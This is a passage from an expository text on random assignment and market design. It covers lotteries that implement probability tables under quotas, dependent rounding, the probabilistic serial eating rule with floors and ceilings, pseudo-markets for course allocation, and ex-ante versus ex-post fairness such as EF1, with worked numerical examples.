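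For a square table with n rows, in which each agent gets one item, a lottery over at most (n − 1)² + 1 assignments can always reproduce the probabilities. *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) derives this from Carathéodory's theorem, which says that any weighted average of points in d-dimensional space is also a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Here d is (n − 1)², because the last row and column follow from the other entries. Ten agents and ten items therefore need at most 82 assignments. Many tables need fewer, but *Quantum Optimization Benchmarking Library* (2025) notes that finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large table.

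### One table, many lotteries

The three-step draw and the list produce different lotteries from the same table. Only five pure assignments meet all the quotas without sending a student to a school where her probability is zero. The columns below give three ways to weight them:

| Schools of students 1, 2, 3, 4 | Lottery of Budish and colleagues | Three-step draw | Another lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
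| A, B, A, C | 0.5 | 5/14 | 0.3 |
| C, A, A, B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C, A | 0.2 | 2/35 | 0 |
| A, B, C, A | 0 | 1/7 | 0.2 |
| B, A, A, C | 0 | 1/7 | 0.2 |

All three lotteries give every student exactly the probabilities in the table, but they differ in which outcomes occur together. Student 1 has a 0.2 chance of school B, and student 3 has a 0.2 chance of school C. These two events always occur together in the first lottery and never in the last.

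The choice of lottery can affect how many agents get an item, even when each agent's probabilities stay the same. Demeulemeester and colleagues describe two items, a and b, with two units each. Agents 1 and 2 each have a one-half chance of a and a one-half chance of b, while agents 3 and 4 each have a one-half chance of a and otherwise get nothing. A single coin toss could give a to agents 1 and 2 on heads, so two agents get an item, and b to agents 1 and 2 and a to agents 3 and 4 on tails, so four do. A better lottery gives a to one of agents 1 and 2 and one of agents 3 and 4, each picked at random, and gives b to the other of agents 1 and 2. Three agents then always get an item.

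Efficiency can also depend on which lottery is chosen. In another example from Demeulemeester and colleagues, item a has two units, and items b and c have one each. Agents 1 and 2 rank them a, b, c, and agents 3 and 4 want only a. From the probabilities that random serial dictatorship produces, they construct a lottery that sometimes gives c to agent 2 while b goes unused. Random serial dictatorship never does this, because agent 2 would take b. Every lottery that implements an ordinally efficient table contains only assignments that are efficient ex post. For an arbitrary table, deciding whether any lottery that implements it has this property is NP-hard. When several lotteries implement the same table, a designer can also choose one with fairer outcomes, or one that is harder for an attacker to predict.

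### Dependent rounding

Computer scientists developed a similar draw for solving optimisation problems. Many of these problems become easy if the answer may contain fractions, but the solver then has to round the fractions to whole numbers without spoiling the answer. Srinivasan handled a single fixed total by adjusting two numbers at a time, and *Dependent rounding and its applications to approximation algorithms* (Gandhi, Khuller and colleagues, 2006) extended the method to tables with rows and columns. For rows and columns, the extended method gives the same guarantee as the Rounding Theorem, and it adds negative correlation within each row and each column.

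A collection of cells is *negatively correlated* if, for every subset T of it, the chance of drawing all the cells in T is no larger than it would be under independent draws, and neither is the chance of drawing none of them:

$$\Pr(\text{all of } T) \le \prod_{(i,a)\in T} x_{ia}, \qquad \Pr(\text{none of } T) \le \prod_{(i,a)\in T} (1-x_{ia}).$$

The random steps create this property. When a cycle passes through a column, one entry x rises by some amount D and another entry y falls by the same amount. Since D is zero on average,

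$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x+D)(y-D)\big] = xy - \mathbb{E}[D^2] \le xy .$$

In the first step of the worked example, the product of students 1 and 2's chances of getting into school A falls from 0.25 to an average of 0.15. By the end, every entry is 0 or 1, so the average product is the chance that both students get into A. The group rule has reduced this chance to zero. If the only constraints are on rows, columns and single cells, a cycle changes at most two entries in any row or column, so the argument extends to larger subsets.

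Negative correlation keeps totals close to their averages even where no rule controls them. For independent draws, Chernoff bounds limit the chance that a sum strays far from its mean. Their proof works with averages of products of the variables, and negative correlation ensures that none of these averages exceeds its value under independence. The same bounds therefore apply, as Panconesi and Srinivasan showed in 1997. For a sum Z with mean μ, one of them is

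$$\Pr\big(Z \le (1-\delta)\mu\big) \le e^{-\mu\delta^2/2}, \qquad 0\le\delta\le 1 .$$

If a school would get an average of 50 pupils who play an instrument over repeated draws, and no quota refers to music, the chance that it gets 25 or fewer such pupils in one draw is under 0.2 per cent.

Chekuri, Vondrák and Zenklusen (2010) proved in *Dependent Randomized Rounding via Exchange Properties of Combinatorial Structures* that negative correlation across all cells is possible for every table of probabilities essentially only when the permitted assignments form a *matroid*. In a matroid, elements can be swapped one for one between any two complete selections so that both remain permitted. A single hierarchy of ceilings has this structure, but two hierarchies together generally do not.

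For two hierarchies, Chekuri and colleagues start with a full list of assignments and merge them two at a time through random swaps. This guarantees negative correlation only among cells that have the same smallest constraint set in one of the hierarchies, ignoring sets that contain a single cell. With plain rows and columns, the guarantee covers each whole row and each whole column. A group quota splits its column into separate parts, and the guarantee doesn't extend across them. In the three-step draw, students 1 and 4 are on opposite sides of the group rule, and both go to school A with probability 1/7, compared with 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 under independent draws.

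Totals across many rows and columns can vary widely. Imagine 100 people in a circle with one item between each pair of neighbours, where each person has a one-half chance of getting the item on her left and a one-half chance of getting the one on her right. If everyone must get exactly one item, there are only two possible assignments, everyone left or everyone right. The number of people who get their left-hand item is 50 on average but always either 0 or 100. No lottery with these probabilities can reduce this variation, because the quotas allow no other assignments.

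Relaxing one side's quotas allows negative correlation to hold for many more combinations of cells. In Harris's *A note on rounding fractional matchings with constant-factor strong negative correlation* (2026), every job goes to exactly one machine, but each machine receives one job only on average. The chance that any two given jobs go to the same machine is at most about 0.8 times what it would be under independent draws, and Harris shows that no comparable method can guarantee a factor below 41/80. Machines can process several jobs in turn, but the same method would sometimes put two students in a dormitory room meant for one.

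## Choosing the probabilities: eating algorithms and pseudo-markets

A lottery can implement a wasteful or unfair table of probabilities as exactly as a good one, so a designer still has to choose the probabilities well. Bogomolnaia and Moulin's eating method (*A new solution to the random assignment problem*, 2001) and Hylland and Zeckhauser's artificial market were both designed for problems in which each person gets one item. Budish and colleagues extended both to group quotas, shared buildings and course schedules.

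### Eating shares of probability

Bogomolnaia and Moulin's *probabilistic serial* mechanism treats each item as a stock of probability. From time 0 to time 1, each agent "eats" her favourite item among those that have not run out, at a speed of one. An agent who spends a quarter of the time on an item gets it with probability one quarter.

In the earlier example with four agents and two items, the eating rule produces the arrangement that all four agents preferred to the result of random serial dictatorship. Agents 1 and 2 start by eating a while agents 3 and 4 eat b, and both items run out at time 1/2. After that, the agents can eat only the *null item*, which stands for getting nothing and never runs out. Each agent ends up with a one-half chance of her favourite and no chance of the other item.

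Budish and colleagues keep the eating rule but change the meaning of "available". Let $x_S(t)$ be the total that agents have eaten within the constraint set $S$ by time $t$. Item $a$ is available to agent $i$ only while every ceiling that applies to the pair has room left:

$$x_S(t) < \overline{q}_S \quad \text{for every constraint set } S \text{ that contains } (i,a).$$

The same item can therefore be closed to one agent and open to another. Each agent must get exactly one item, which may be the null item. The ceilings on items may cover whole columns, parts of columns or blocks of columns, but they must form a hierarchy. Together with the row constraints they form a bihierarchy, so a lottery can always implement the final table of probabilities.

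In their example, school a has two seats and school b has one, but students 1, 2 and 3 may together take only one seat at a. Students 1 and 2 prefer a to b, students 3 and 4 prefer b to a, and all four prefer either school to nothing. Students 1 and 2 start eating a, and students 3 and 4 start eating b. At time 1/2 the group has used up its one seat at a, and b is full. Student 4 is outside the group, so she can move to the other seat at a, while the other three can eat only the null item.

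Random serial dictatorship can respect the same rules if each student, in her turn, takes the best item that does not break a quota. The two procedures give these probabilities:

| | Eating: a | Eating: b | Eating: nothing | Serial dictatorship: a | Serial dictatorship: b | Serial dictatorship: nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students 1 and 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 11/24 | 1/12 | 11/24 |
| Student 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/2 |
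| Student 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 7/12 | 5/12 | 0 |

Two coin tosses produce the probabilities in the eating algorithm's table. The first decides whether student 1 or student 2 goes to a, and the second decides whether student 3 or student 4 goes to b. If student 4 loses the second toss, she goes to a instead.

Under the serial dictatorship table, student 1 could trade her 1/12 chance of b for student 3's 1/12 chance of a. Both would gain, and the group's total at a would not change. The eating table leaves no such trade. Students 3 and 4 do better under it than under the serial dictatorship table whatever their utilities, but students 1 and 2 gain 1/24 in their chance of a and lose 1/12 in their chance of b, so they are better off only if they value b less than half as much as a.

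### Why the eating table is efficient

Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that the eating table is always ordinally efficient. To see why, suppose some agents could all gain by passing shares around a circle. Ann gives up some of a for some of b, which she prefers. She ate a only after b had run out, so b ran out before a. Likewise, whoever gives up b for an item they prefer ate b only after that item had run out, so it ran out before b. Continuing around the circle back to a would mean that a ran out before itself, which is impossible, so no such circle exists.

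With group quotas and shared buildings, this argument needs repair for two reasons. Some trades would break a quota, and agents can sometimes gain without trading, for example if one programme in a building grows while another shrinks. Budish and colleagues therefore track pairs of agent and item rather than items alone. Suppose Ann gives up some of a, which makes room for Bob at b. Every full constraint set that contains the pair (Bob, b) must then also contain (Ann, a), or giving up a would not help him. So when one of those sets filled up and closed b to Bob, it also closed a to Ann, unless a was already closed to her. Any item that an agent gives up also closed to her later than the one she wants instead. Along a circle of improvements, closing times therefore never fall, and they rise each time an agent swaps a worse item for a better one, which is impossible because the circle ends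 where it began.

### Envy between people with different quotas

Without group quotas, the eating table is envy-free. Everyone has the same choice of items at every moment, so each agent always eats something she likes at least as much as what anyone else is eating. Group quotas give agents different choices. In the example, students 1, 2 and 3 all envy student 4, who is certain of a seat. Budish and colleagues argue that such envy may be acceptable, because the planner limited one group to favour another.

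They prove a weaker property, *constrained envy-freeness*. If agent $i$'s lottery does not stochastically dominate agent $j$'s in $i$'s own ranking, then some full constraint set contains $i$'s pair with an item but not $j$'s pair with the same item. Agents who face the same quotas therefore never envy one another. Random serial dictatorship does not have this property. Under it, students 1 and 3 face the same quotas, but student 1 has a 13/24 chance of a place at some school and student 3 has a 12/24 chance. If student 3 cares mostly about getting a place somewhere, she envies student 1.

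A designer might want a stronger guarantee, that one agent envies another only if swapping their lotteries would break a quota. The eating rule does not provide this, because students 1 and 4 could swap lotteries without breaking any quota, and student 1 would gain.

### Incentives to misreport

The eating rule is not strategy-proof. Suppose Ann and Bob rank three items a, b, c, Carl ranks them b, c, a, and there is one unit of each. If everyone is truthful, Ann and Bob finish a at time 1/2 and then share what is left of b with Carl. Ann's chances of a, b and c are 1/2, 1/6 and 1/3. If she instead ranks b first and a second, she eats b with Carl until it runs out and then joins Bob in eating a, and her chances become 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If a is worth 1 to her and c nothing, she gains from lying whenever b is worth more than 3/4.

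The lie also halves Ann's chance of a, so for some utilities that fit her ranking, it doesn't help her. Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no agent can lie to obtain a different lottery that stochastically dominates her truthful one, a property called *weak strategy-proofness*. Budish and colleagues extended the result to their ceilings. The proof starts with the agent's favourite item. If she spends some time eating other items instead, her favourite may stay available for longer, but by no more than the time she spent away. She therefore cannot eat more of it than she would by telling the truth. If she eats the same amount, she never left it early, and the same argument applies to her second choice.

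Kojima and Manea proved in 2010 that truth-telling becomes a dominant strategy under the original mechanism once the market is large enough. Budish and colleagues conjecture that the result extends to their version.

No other eating rule could remove the problem altogether, because Bogomolnaia and Moulin proved that no mechanism can combine strategy-proofness, ordinal efficiency and equal treatment when there are four or more agents. Mennle and Seuken prove a stronger version from two consequences of strategy-proofness. When an agent swaps two adjacent items in her ranking, her chances of getting any item ranked above both must stay the same, as must her chances of getting any item ranked below both.

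Their proof starts with four agents who all rank four items a, b, c, d, so equal treatment gives each agent a 1/4 chance of each item. Now agent 4 swaps c and d. Her chances of a and b stay at 1/4. She cannot have any chance of c, because the others would trade their chances of d for it, so her chance of d must be 1/2. Similar steps fix or narrow down the probabilities for several other sets of rankings. In the last two sets, agents 1 and 2 rank the items a, b, c, d, and agent 4 ranks them a, d, b, c. Agent 3 ranks them a, b, d, c in one case and b, a, d, c in the other. Her chance of c must be 1/6 in the first case and at most 1/12 in the second. But she only swapped a and b, which she ranks above c, so her chance of c should be the same in both cases.

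With three or fewer agents, every table that is efficient ex post is also ordinally efficient, so random serial dictatorship has all three properties. In larger markets a designer has to choose, because random serial dictatorship gives up ordinal efficiency and the eating rule gives up full strategy-proofness. According to *Efficiency, Envy, and Incentives* (2025), bundled probabilistic serial, which extends eating to bundles of items, is strategy-proof only in the large, meaning that the gain from lying vanishes as the market grows.

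### Minimum quotas

Budish and colleagues allow no floors in their eating rule, apart from the requirement that everyone gets exactly one item. The rule closes an item when a ceiling fills up, but it doesn't make anyone eat an unpopular item, so time can run out before a floor is met. They suggest replacing floors with ceilings where possible. For example, a school that wants a minimum number of poor students could cap the number of rich ones, which may work well if poor students want to go there.

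Bojko (2020), in *The Probabilistic Serial and Random Priority Mechanisms with Minimum Quotas*, handles floors directly. Students eat freely until the eating time left is only just enough to fill the remaining floors. With $n$ students, a floor $l_p$ for each project $p$ and $e_p(t)$ for the amount already eaten, this happens at the first time $t$ when

$$n(1-t) = \sum_p \max\{0,\; l_p - e_p(t)\}.$$

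From then on, students may eat only from projects that are still below their floors.

Bojko's example has four students and three projects. Project b needs at least two students and c needs at least one. Without floors, everyone would get her first choice. Students 1 and 2 start with a and students 3 and 4 with b. At time 1/2, the four students have two units of eating time left, and b and c each lack one unit, so a closes. The final table is:

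| Student and ranking | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1: a, b, c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Student 2: a, c, b | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Students 3 and 4: b, a, c | 0 | 5/6 | 1/6 |

The floors also give students a reason to lie, which they did not have before. If student 3 claims that a is her favourite, a closes earlier, at time 1/3, and her row becomes 1/3, 5/9 and 1/9. She is then less likely to get c, but also less likely to get b.

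Bojko proves that the rule is ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategy-proof. The proof of weak strategy-proofness relies on whole-number quotas. If quotas may be fractions, no mechanism has all three properties when there are at least two students and three projects.

*Random Matching with Minimums* reached the same rule in 2026 for the case in which each agent gets one item. Its derivation is different and identifies which partly eaten tables can still be extended to a complete table that meets every quota. These are the tables in which, for every set of items with floors, the total assigned to all the other items is at most the number of agents minus the sum of those floors. In Bojko's example, b and c need three of the four students, so a can take only one on average and closes after one unit.

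Like the earlier minimums for schools A and B, these ceilings need not form a bihierarchy. The draw still works because the ceilings are used only during the eating, and the finished table satisfies the original floors and ceilings on whole columns.

The paper also gives a fast algorithm for the case where each agent gets one item, which takes at most two steps per item plus two. Balbuzanov's earlier method handles any constraints, but it requires a list of every permitted pure assignment. With 10 agents and 12 different items, there are already 239,500,800 of them. When agents get several items each, the 2026 rule remains ordinally efficient and envy-free, but it is no longer weakly strategy-proof. Kojima proved in 2009 that no mechanism can have all three properties in that setting.

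Floors for particular groups of students are even harder to handle. Bojko reports a result by Ashlagi and co-authors that when schools set floors and ceilings for each type of student, no mechanism can be at once ordinally efficient, envy-free within each type and weakly strategy-proof. With group ceilings alone, the eating rule of Budish and colleagues has all three properties when students always have an outside option.

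*Constrained Serial Rule on the Full Preference Domain* (Shende, 2020) gives up weak strategy-proofness in order to allow any linear constraints on the probability table, including floors, and to let agents rank items as equally good. The mechanism replaces eating with a linear programme solved at each stage. The programme maximises the smallest total chance that any agent has of getting an item from her top group, subject to the table still having a feasible completion. The mechanism then fixes the shares of the agents who prevent this minimum from being higher, and they move on to their next group.

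The result is efficient given the constraints, and agents whom the constraints treat identically do not envy one another. Shende handles ties as in Katta and Sethuraman's *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain* (2004), which adapted the original eating rule to tied preferences. Katta and Sethuraman later proved that with ties no mechanism can be ordinally efficient, envy-free and weakly strategy-proof at once. Shende's constraints apply to the table of probabilities, so a designer still has to check that a lottery can produce those probabilities.

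### A market for probability

Eating rules cannot account for how strongly people prefer one item to another. In the three-job example from Hylland and Zeckhauser, the eating rule would give everyone a one-third chance of each job, although job B is worth 80 to the third person and only 10 to the others.

Now give each person one unit of artificial money and set prices of 2 for a whole probability share of A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The first two people each buy a half share of A and take a half share of C for free. The third could do the same and expect a utility of 50, half the value of A, but for the same money she can have B for certain, which is worth 80 to her. Supply meets demand, and the outcome is the arrangement that was better for all three.

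The *generalized pseudo-market* of Budish and colleagues extends this idea to people who want several items, such as students choosing courses. Student $i$ reports a value $v_{ia}$ for each course $a$ and a hierarchy of ceilings on her own schedule. For example, Harvard Business School students take ten courses a year, with five in each semester and at most one at any given time. These limits form a hierarchy because they are nested. Each course has $q_a$ seats, and each student has the same budget $B$. The mechanism looks for prices $p^*$ and a table $X^*$ that meet two conditions.

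Each student's row $x_i^*$ must be the best she can afford, where $\mathcal{X}_i$ is the set of rows that respect her ceilings:

$$x_i^* \text{ maximises } \sum_a v_{ia}x_{ia} \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i \in \mathcal{X}_i \ \text{ and }\ \sum_a p_a^* x_{ia} \le B .$$

The market for each course must also clear:

$$\sum_i x_{ia}^* \le q_a, \quad\text{with equality whenever } p_a^* > 0 .$$

Only courses with a price of zero can have empty seats. The students' ceilings form one hierarchy and the course capacities form the other, so a lottery can implement $X^*$. Because values are additive, each student's expected utility in that lottery equals the value of the row of $X^*$ she bought.

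### Why suitable prices exist

Standard theorems on market equilibrium assume that people always want more of something. Here a student whose schedule is full of her favourite courses wants nothing else, so Budish and colleagues prove separately that an equilibrium exists. Their proof first trims the prices $p$, raising any negative price to zero and lowering any price above $nB$ to $nB$, where $n$ is the number of students. It then adds to each course's trimmed price the excess demand at the trimmed prices, meaning demand minus seats. The new prices are $t(p) + z(t(p))$, where $t(p)$ is the trimmed prices and $z$ is excess demand.

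Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some price list $p^*$ reproduces itself under this adjustment. The theorem needs each student's set of best choices to be non-empty and convex, and to vary without sudden jumps as prices change. A student can always afford to buy nothing, and her ceilings limit how much she can want, so she always has a best choice. A mixture of two equally good affordable choices is just as good and also affordable. For the self-reproducing prices, each course falls into one of these cases:

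- **Its price is between 0 and $nB$.** Trimming changes nothing, so excess demand must be zero.
- **Its price is below 0.** After trimming, the course is free and has seats to spare, which the equilibrium conditions allow.
- **Its price is above $nB$.** Demand would have to exceed the number of seats. But at a price of $nB$ all the students' money together buys only one seat, so this case can't occur.

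The trimmed prices are therefore equilibrium prices.

This argument fails at the start when students have floors, because a student may be unable to afford any schedule that meets their floor. Hylland and Zeckhauser faced the same problem, since each person in their model must take exactly one job, and they solved it by keeping at least one job free. Budish and colleagues show that this method fails when students want several courses and have different floors. If one student must take exactly one of courses a and b, and another exactly one of b and c, each pair needs a free course. Two price lists can each meet this condition while their average does not, but the fixed-point theorem needs a set of prices closed under averaging.

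### Efficiency and envy in the market

Suppose another table made some student better off and no student worse off. Any student who is better off must have a row that costs more than her budget, or she would have bought it. Any student who is equally well off must have a row that costs at least as much as her original one, because otherwise she could have used the money saved to move slightly towards her favourite schedule and do better. The new table therefore costs more in total than $X^*$ at the equilibrium prices, so it must contain more of some course with a positive price. But every such course was already full, so the new table is not feasible. Therefore $X^*$ is efficient ex ante. Every assignment in the lottery is then efficient ex post, because an improvement to one possible outcome would also improve the lottery.

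The step about equally well-off students requires each student to have a single favourite schedule, ignoring prices. Budish and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. One student wants one course and values a, b and c equally. Another wants two courses and values a, b and c at 2, 1 and 1. If each has a budget of 2 and the prices are 2, 1 and 1, the first student may buy a, leaving b and c for the second. If the first student took b instead, she would be just as happy, and the second could have a and c. A mechanism avoids this problem if it gives each student the cheapest of her equally good schedules.

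The assignment is envy-free because all students have the same budget and face the same prices. Each student could have bought any row that another student bought, and would have done so if she had preferred it.

A student may still gain by misreporting her values if this changes the prices. *A Pseudo-Market Approach to Allocation with Priorities* (He, Miralles and colleagues, 2018) proved that this incentive vanishes as the market grows, which was a new result even for Hylland and Zeckhauser's original market. The paper's version of the market also lets prices depend on each student's priority at a school. As of 2013, the only practical use that Budish and colleagues knew of for either the original eating algorithm or the original pseudo-market was dividing an estate.

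### Roles and diminishing value

In the market described so far, a course is worth the same to a student whatever else she takes, but a second finance course may be worth less to her than the first. Budish and colleagues therefore let students value a course differently in different *roles*, using a reporting language from Milgrom's work on *assignment messages*.

In their example, a student wants two courses out of two in finance (f1 and f2), one in marketing (m1) and one in strategy (s1). She is especially keen to take at least one finance course, so she reports these values:

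| Role | Maximum in this role | f1 | f2 | m1 | s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First finance course | 1 | 15 | 11 | | |
| Any other course | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |

The value of a schedule is the highest total she can reach by assigning its courses to roles:

| Schedule | f1, f2 | f1, m1 | f1, s1 | f2, m1 | f2, s1 | m1, s1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 21 | 23 | 19 | 19 | 15 | 12 |

f2 is worth 11 by itself, but it adds only 6 to a schedule that already includes f1. Her best pair is therefore f1 and m1, although m1 alone is worth less than f2 alone.

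Roles can also describe positions to fill. A baseball team might need one centre fielder and one first baseman. Player a is worth 20 in either position, player b is worth 14 in centre field and 8 at first base, and player c is worth 12 in centre field and 10 at first base. If a is on the team, c plays centre field and adds 12, but if b is on the team instead, c plays first base and adds only 10.

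The mechanism gives each student one row for every role. Limits on roles cover parts of rows, whole rows or blocks of rows, so they belong to the agents' hierarchy. The rule that a student can take f1 only once covers the cells for f1 in all of her rows, which are part of a column, so it belongs to the items' hierarchy. The structure remains a bihierarchy, so a lottery can assign both the courses and their roles.

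### Items that are worth more together

Roles cannot represent *complementarities*, where two items together are worth more than the sum of their separate values. In the best assignment of any pair of courses to roles, each course could keep its role without the other, because all the limits are ceilings and removing a course never breaks a ceiling. The separate values of the two courses therefore add up to at least the value of the pair.

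A table of probabilities doesn't contain enough information to value items that are worth more together than apart. Suppose a lecture course and its laboratory class are worth 10 together and nothing apart, and a student has a one-half chance of each. Her expected value is 5 if the lottery always gives her both or neither, but 0 if it always gives her exactly one. The table is the same in both cases, so a student buying separate probability shares in a pseudo-market can't work out their expected value from the table.

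Budish's A-CEEI mechanism lets students rank whole schedules in any way they like. They buy definite seats instead of shares of probability, but demand can differ slightly from supply.

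## Limiting unfairness in the assignment that is drawn

Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing four items, a, b, c and d, which both value at 10, 8, 5 and 1. Each has a one-half chance of getting any given item, so each expects a value of 12 out of 24, and neither envies the other before the draw. But a coin toss that gives one of them {a, b} and the other {c, d} has the same probabilities and leaves one with 18 and the other with 6, so the designer has to rule out such lopsided lotteries.

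### Limiting the role of luck

Budish and colleagues limit this unfairness by adding constraints. They group each agent's favourite item, her top two, her top three and so on, and require the number of items she gets from each group to equal the expected number, rounded up or down. For Ann and Bob the expected numbers are 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, so each must get exactly one of a and b, and two items in all. This leaves two kinds of split. Either one person gets a and c and the other gets b and d, for totals of 15 and 9, or one gets b and c and the other gets a and d, for totals of 13 and 11.

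An agent's groups are nested inside one another and inside her row, so they fit into the agents' hierarchy. The structure remains a bihierarchy, and a suitable lottery therefore exists. This works only if the original constraints on the agents' side are all on whole rows. If b and d were courses that met at the same hour, a ceiling on {b, d} would overlap Ann's top two, {a, b}, without either set containing the other. Quotas on the items' side, such as group quotas at a school, do not create this problem.

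Budish and colleagues call the result the *utility guarantee*. It assumes additive values, meaning a bundle is worth the sum of its items. The value of an agent's bundle differs between any two draws by at most the gap in value between the best and worst items that she might get but is not certain to get. Her bundle's value in any draw is therefore also within that gap of its expected value. For Ann, the gap is 10 − 1 = 9.

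To see why, let $N_k$ be the number of items Ann gets from her top $k$. The value of her bundle is then

$$(10-8)N_1 + (8-5)N_2 + (5-1)N_3 + 1\cdot N_4 .$$

Rounding lets each $N_k$ vary by at most one between draws, and $N_4$ is always 2, so the value can vary by at most 2 + 3 + 4 = 9. Here it varies by only 6, because $N_2$ is always 1.

The guarantee adds nothing for someone who gets a single item, since the values of two items she might get can never differ by more than those of the best and the worst. It is strongest when people get many items. Suppose two people with the same values divide 20 items worth 20, 19 and so on down to 1, ten items each. The extra constraints ensure that no split is more unequal than 110 against 100, whereas without them one person could get the ten best items, worth 155, and the other would get items worth 55.

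More than one split can satisfy the guarantee. One way to choose among them is to minimise the sum of the variances of the agents' values, as in *On Best-of-Both-Worlds Fairness via Sum-of-Variances Minimization* (2026). For Ann and Bob's table, this leaves only the 13 against 11 split, and a coin toss decides who gets which bundle.

The same argument limits envy between two people who have the same values and the same row of probabilities. Budish and colleagues state this limit for any two people with identical values who like their lotteries equally well, but that claim is too strong. Suppose Ann gets an item worth 6 or one worth 4, with equal chances, so her gap is 2. Bob has the same values but gets an item worth 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. Both expect 5, yet whenever Bob wins, Ann is behind by at least 4, which is more than her gap. The value each person receives is within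 their own gap of the shared expected value, so the sum of the two gaps is a safe limit.

### Fairness on both sides of a match

When the columns are also agents with preferences, as in matching teams from two sports leagues, Budish and colleagues add the nested groups to the columns as well as the rows. The original constraints must then apply only to whole rows, whole columns and single cells, because a group quota inside a column could partly overlap the new sets.

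Their example has two leagues of four teams, in which every team plays six games against the other league. Treating all opponents alike means 1.5 games per pair. The planner ranks the teams in each league by strength, for instance by last season's results, and adds the nested groups on both sides. Every team must then play the strongest opponent once or twice, the two strongest exactly three times in total, and the three strongest four or five times. One schedule that meets these conditions is:

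| | Opponent 1 (strongest) | Opponent 2 | Opponent 3 | Opponent 4 (weakest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Team 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Team 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Team 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With the nested groups, two teams' schedules differ in difficulty by at most the gap between one game against the strongest opponent and one against the weakest. Without them, one team could play the two strongest opponents twice each and the two weakest once each, while another team in its league did the reverse. Choosing the dates is a separate, harder problem.

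### No envy before the draw, little after it

The utility guarantee limits how much the value of a person's own bundle can vary, but envy also depends on how she values other people's bundles. The nested groups in Bob's row follow Bob's ranking, so if there are at least three agents and Ann's tastes differ from his, the value of his bundle can vary much more for her than for him.

EF1 compares bundles directly and requires that any envy disappear when some item is removed from the envied bundle. Rupert Freeman, Nisarg Shah and Rohit Vaish asked in *Best of Both Worlds* whether a lottery could be exactly envy-free ex ante and still produce only EF1 assignments. An obvious candidate is to order the agents randomly and have them take turns picking one item at a time, always in the same order. Every result is EF1, because each agent likes her first pick at least as much as anyone else's second,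 her second at least as much as anyone else's third, and so on.

This procedure is also *proportional* ex ante, meaning that each of the $n$ agents expects at least $1/n$ of her value for all the items together. An agent who picks in place $k$ gets a first item at least as good as her $k$th favourite, a second at least as good as her $(n+k)$th favourite, and so on. Averaging over all places in the order gives her the $1/n$ share. But the procedure is not envy-free ex ante. With one item per agent it is random serial dictatorship, under which an agent can expect more value from another agent's allocation than from her own.

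The eating algorithm is envy-free ex ante, and its lottery can be chosen so that every draw is EF1. Freeman et al. do this by stopping the eating after one unit of time, drawing one item for each agent, and starting again with the remaining items. Aziz's *Simultaneously Achieving Ex-ante and Ex-post Fairness* (2020) gives a simpler method that keeps the eating algorithm's original table of probabilities.

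Aziz's method treats each agent as several *representatives*, one for each unit of eating time. Suppose that Ann ranks the four items a, b, c, d, while Bob ranks them a, c, b, d. Both eat a until time 1/2. Ann then eats b and Bob eats c until time 3/2, and they share d at the end. The table for their representatives is:

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, first unit of time | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
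| Bob, first unit of time | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Ann, second unit of time | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Bob, second unit of time | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row and column sums to one, so by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem there is a lottery over assignments with these probabilities. In this example, the lottery is a single coin toss. On heads, Ann gets a and b and Bob gets c and d. On tails, Ann gets b and d and Bob gets a and c. If the items do not divide evenly among the agents, one can add worthless dummy items until they do.

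Every draw is EF1 for much the same reason as when agents take turns. Any item that someone gets for the second unit of time was still available throughout the first, when Ann was eating only her best remaining items. She therefore likes her first item at least as much as Bob's second, her second at least as much as his third, and so on. Removing Bob's first item thus ends any envy she has.

Restarting the eating after each draw can waste value. If Ann gets a and Bob gets c in the first round, both next want b, so they toss a coin for it. Across all outcomes, Ann has a 1/4 chance of c and Bob has a 1/4 chance of b, and both would prefer to swap these chances. Aziz's version avoids this because it keeps the eating table, which is ordinally efficient when nobody has ties in their ranking. Both fairness properties hold for any additive values that fit the agents' rankings. The four researchers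 merged their results in a 2024 version of *Best of Both Worlds*.

### What efficiency rules out

Ordinal efficiency is a weak standard when the designer knows people's actual values. The joint paper shows that stronger kinds of efficiency conflict with these fairness guarantees.

Suppose item a is worth 7 to Ann and 4 to Bob, and three identical vouchers are each worth 1 to Ann and 2 to Bob. Both rank a first, so a lottery that is envy-free for all values fitting the rankings must give each of them a one-half chance of a. When Bob gets a, EF1 requires Ann to have at least two vouchers. But Ann would gain by trading two vouchers for a, and Bob would lose nothing, so the assignment is inefficient. Therefore, no method that uses only rankings can guarantee envy-freeness ex ante together with EF1 and efficiency ex post. A method that uses the actual values can give Ann a and Bob the vouchers,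 and neither will envy the other.

Another example uses a stricter test, which requires an assignment to be efficient even compared with dividing the items into shares. A lamp is worth 1 to both Ann and Bob, and a desk is worth 2 to Ann and 3 to Bob. EF1 requires each of them to get one item. If Ann had the desk and Bob the lamp, Bob could do better at no loss to Ann if she took the lamp and half the desk, worth 2 to her, and he took the other half, worth 1.5 to him. Only the opposite assignment meets both requirements, so Ann would get the lamp in every draw and always envy Bob.

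This also affects the pseudo-market. A lottery that is efficient ex ante contains only assignments that pass the stricter test, so an efficient and envy-free table of probabilities cannot always be produced by drawing only EF1 assignments. With equal budgets, Ann buys the lamp and a quarter of the desk, and Bob buys the other three quarters. Ann gets both items a quarter of the time, and Bob would then envy her even if the desk were removed from her bundle.

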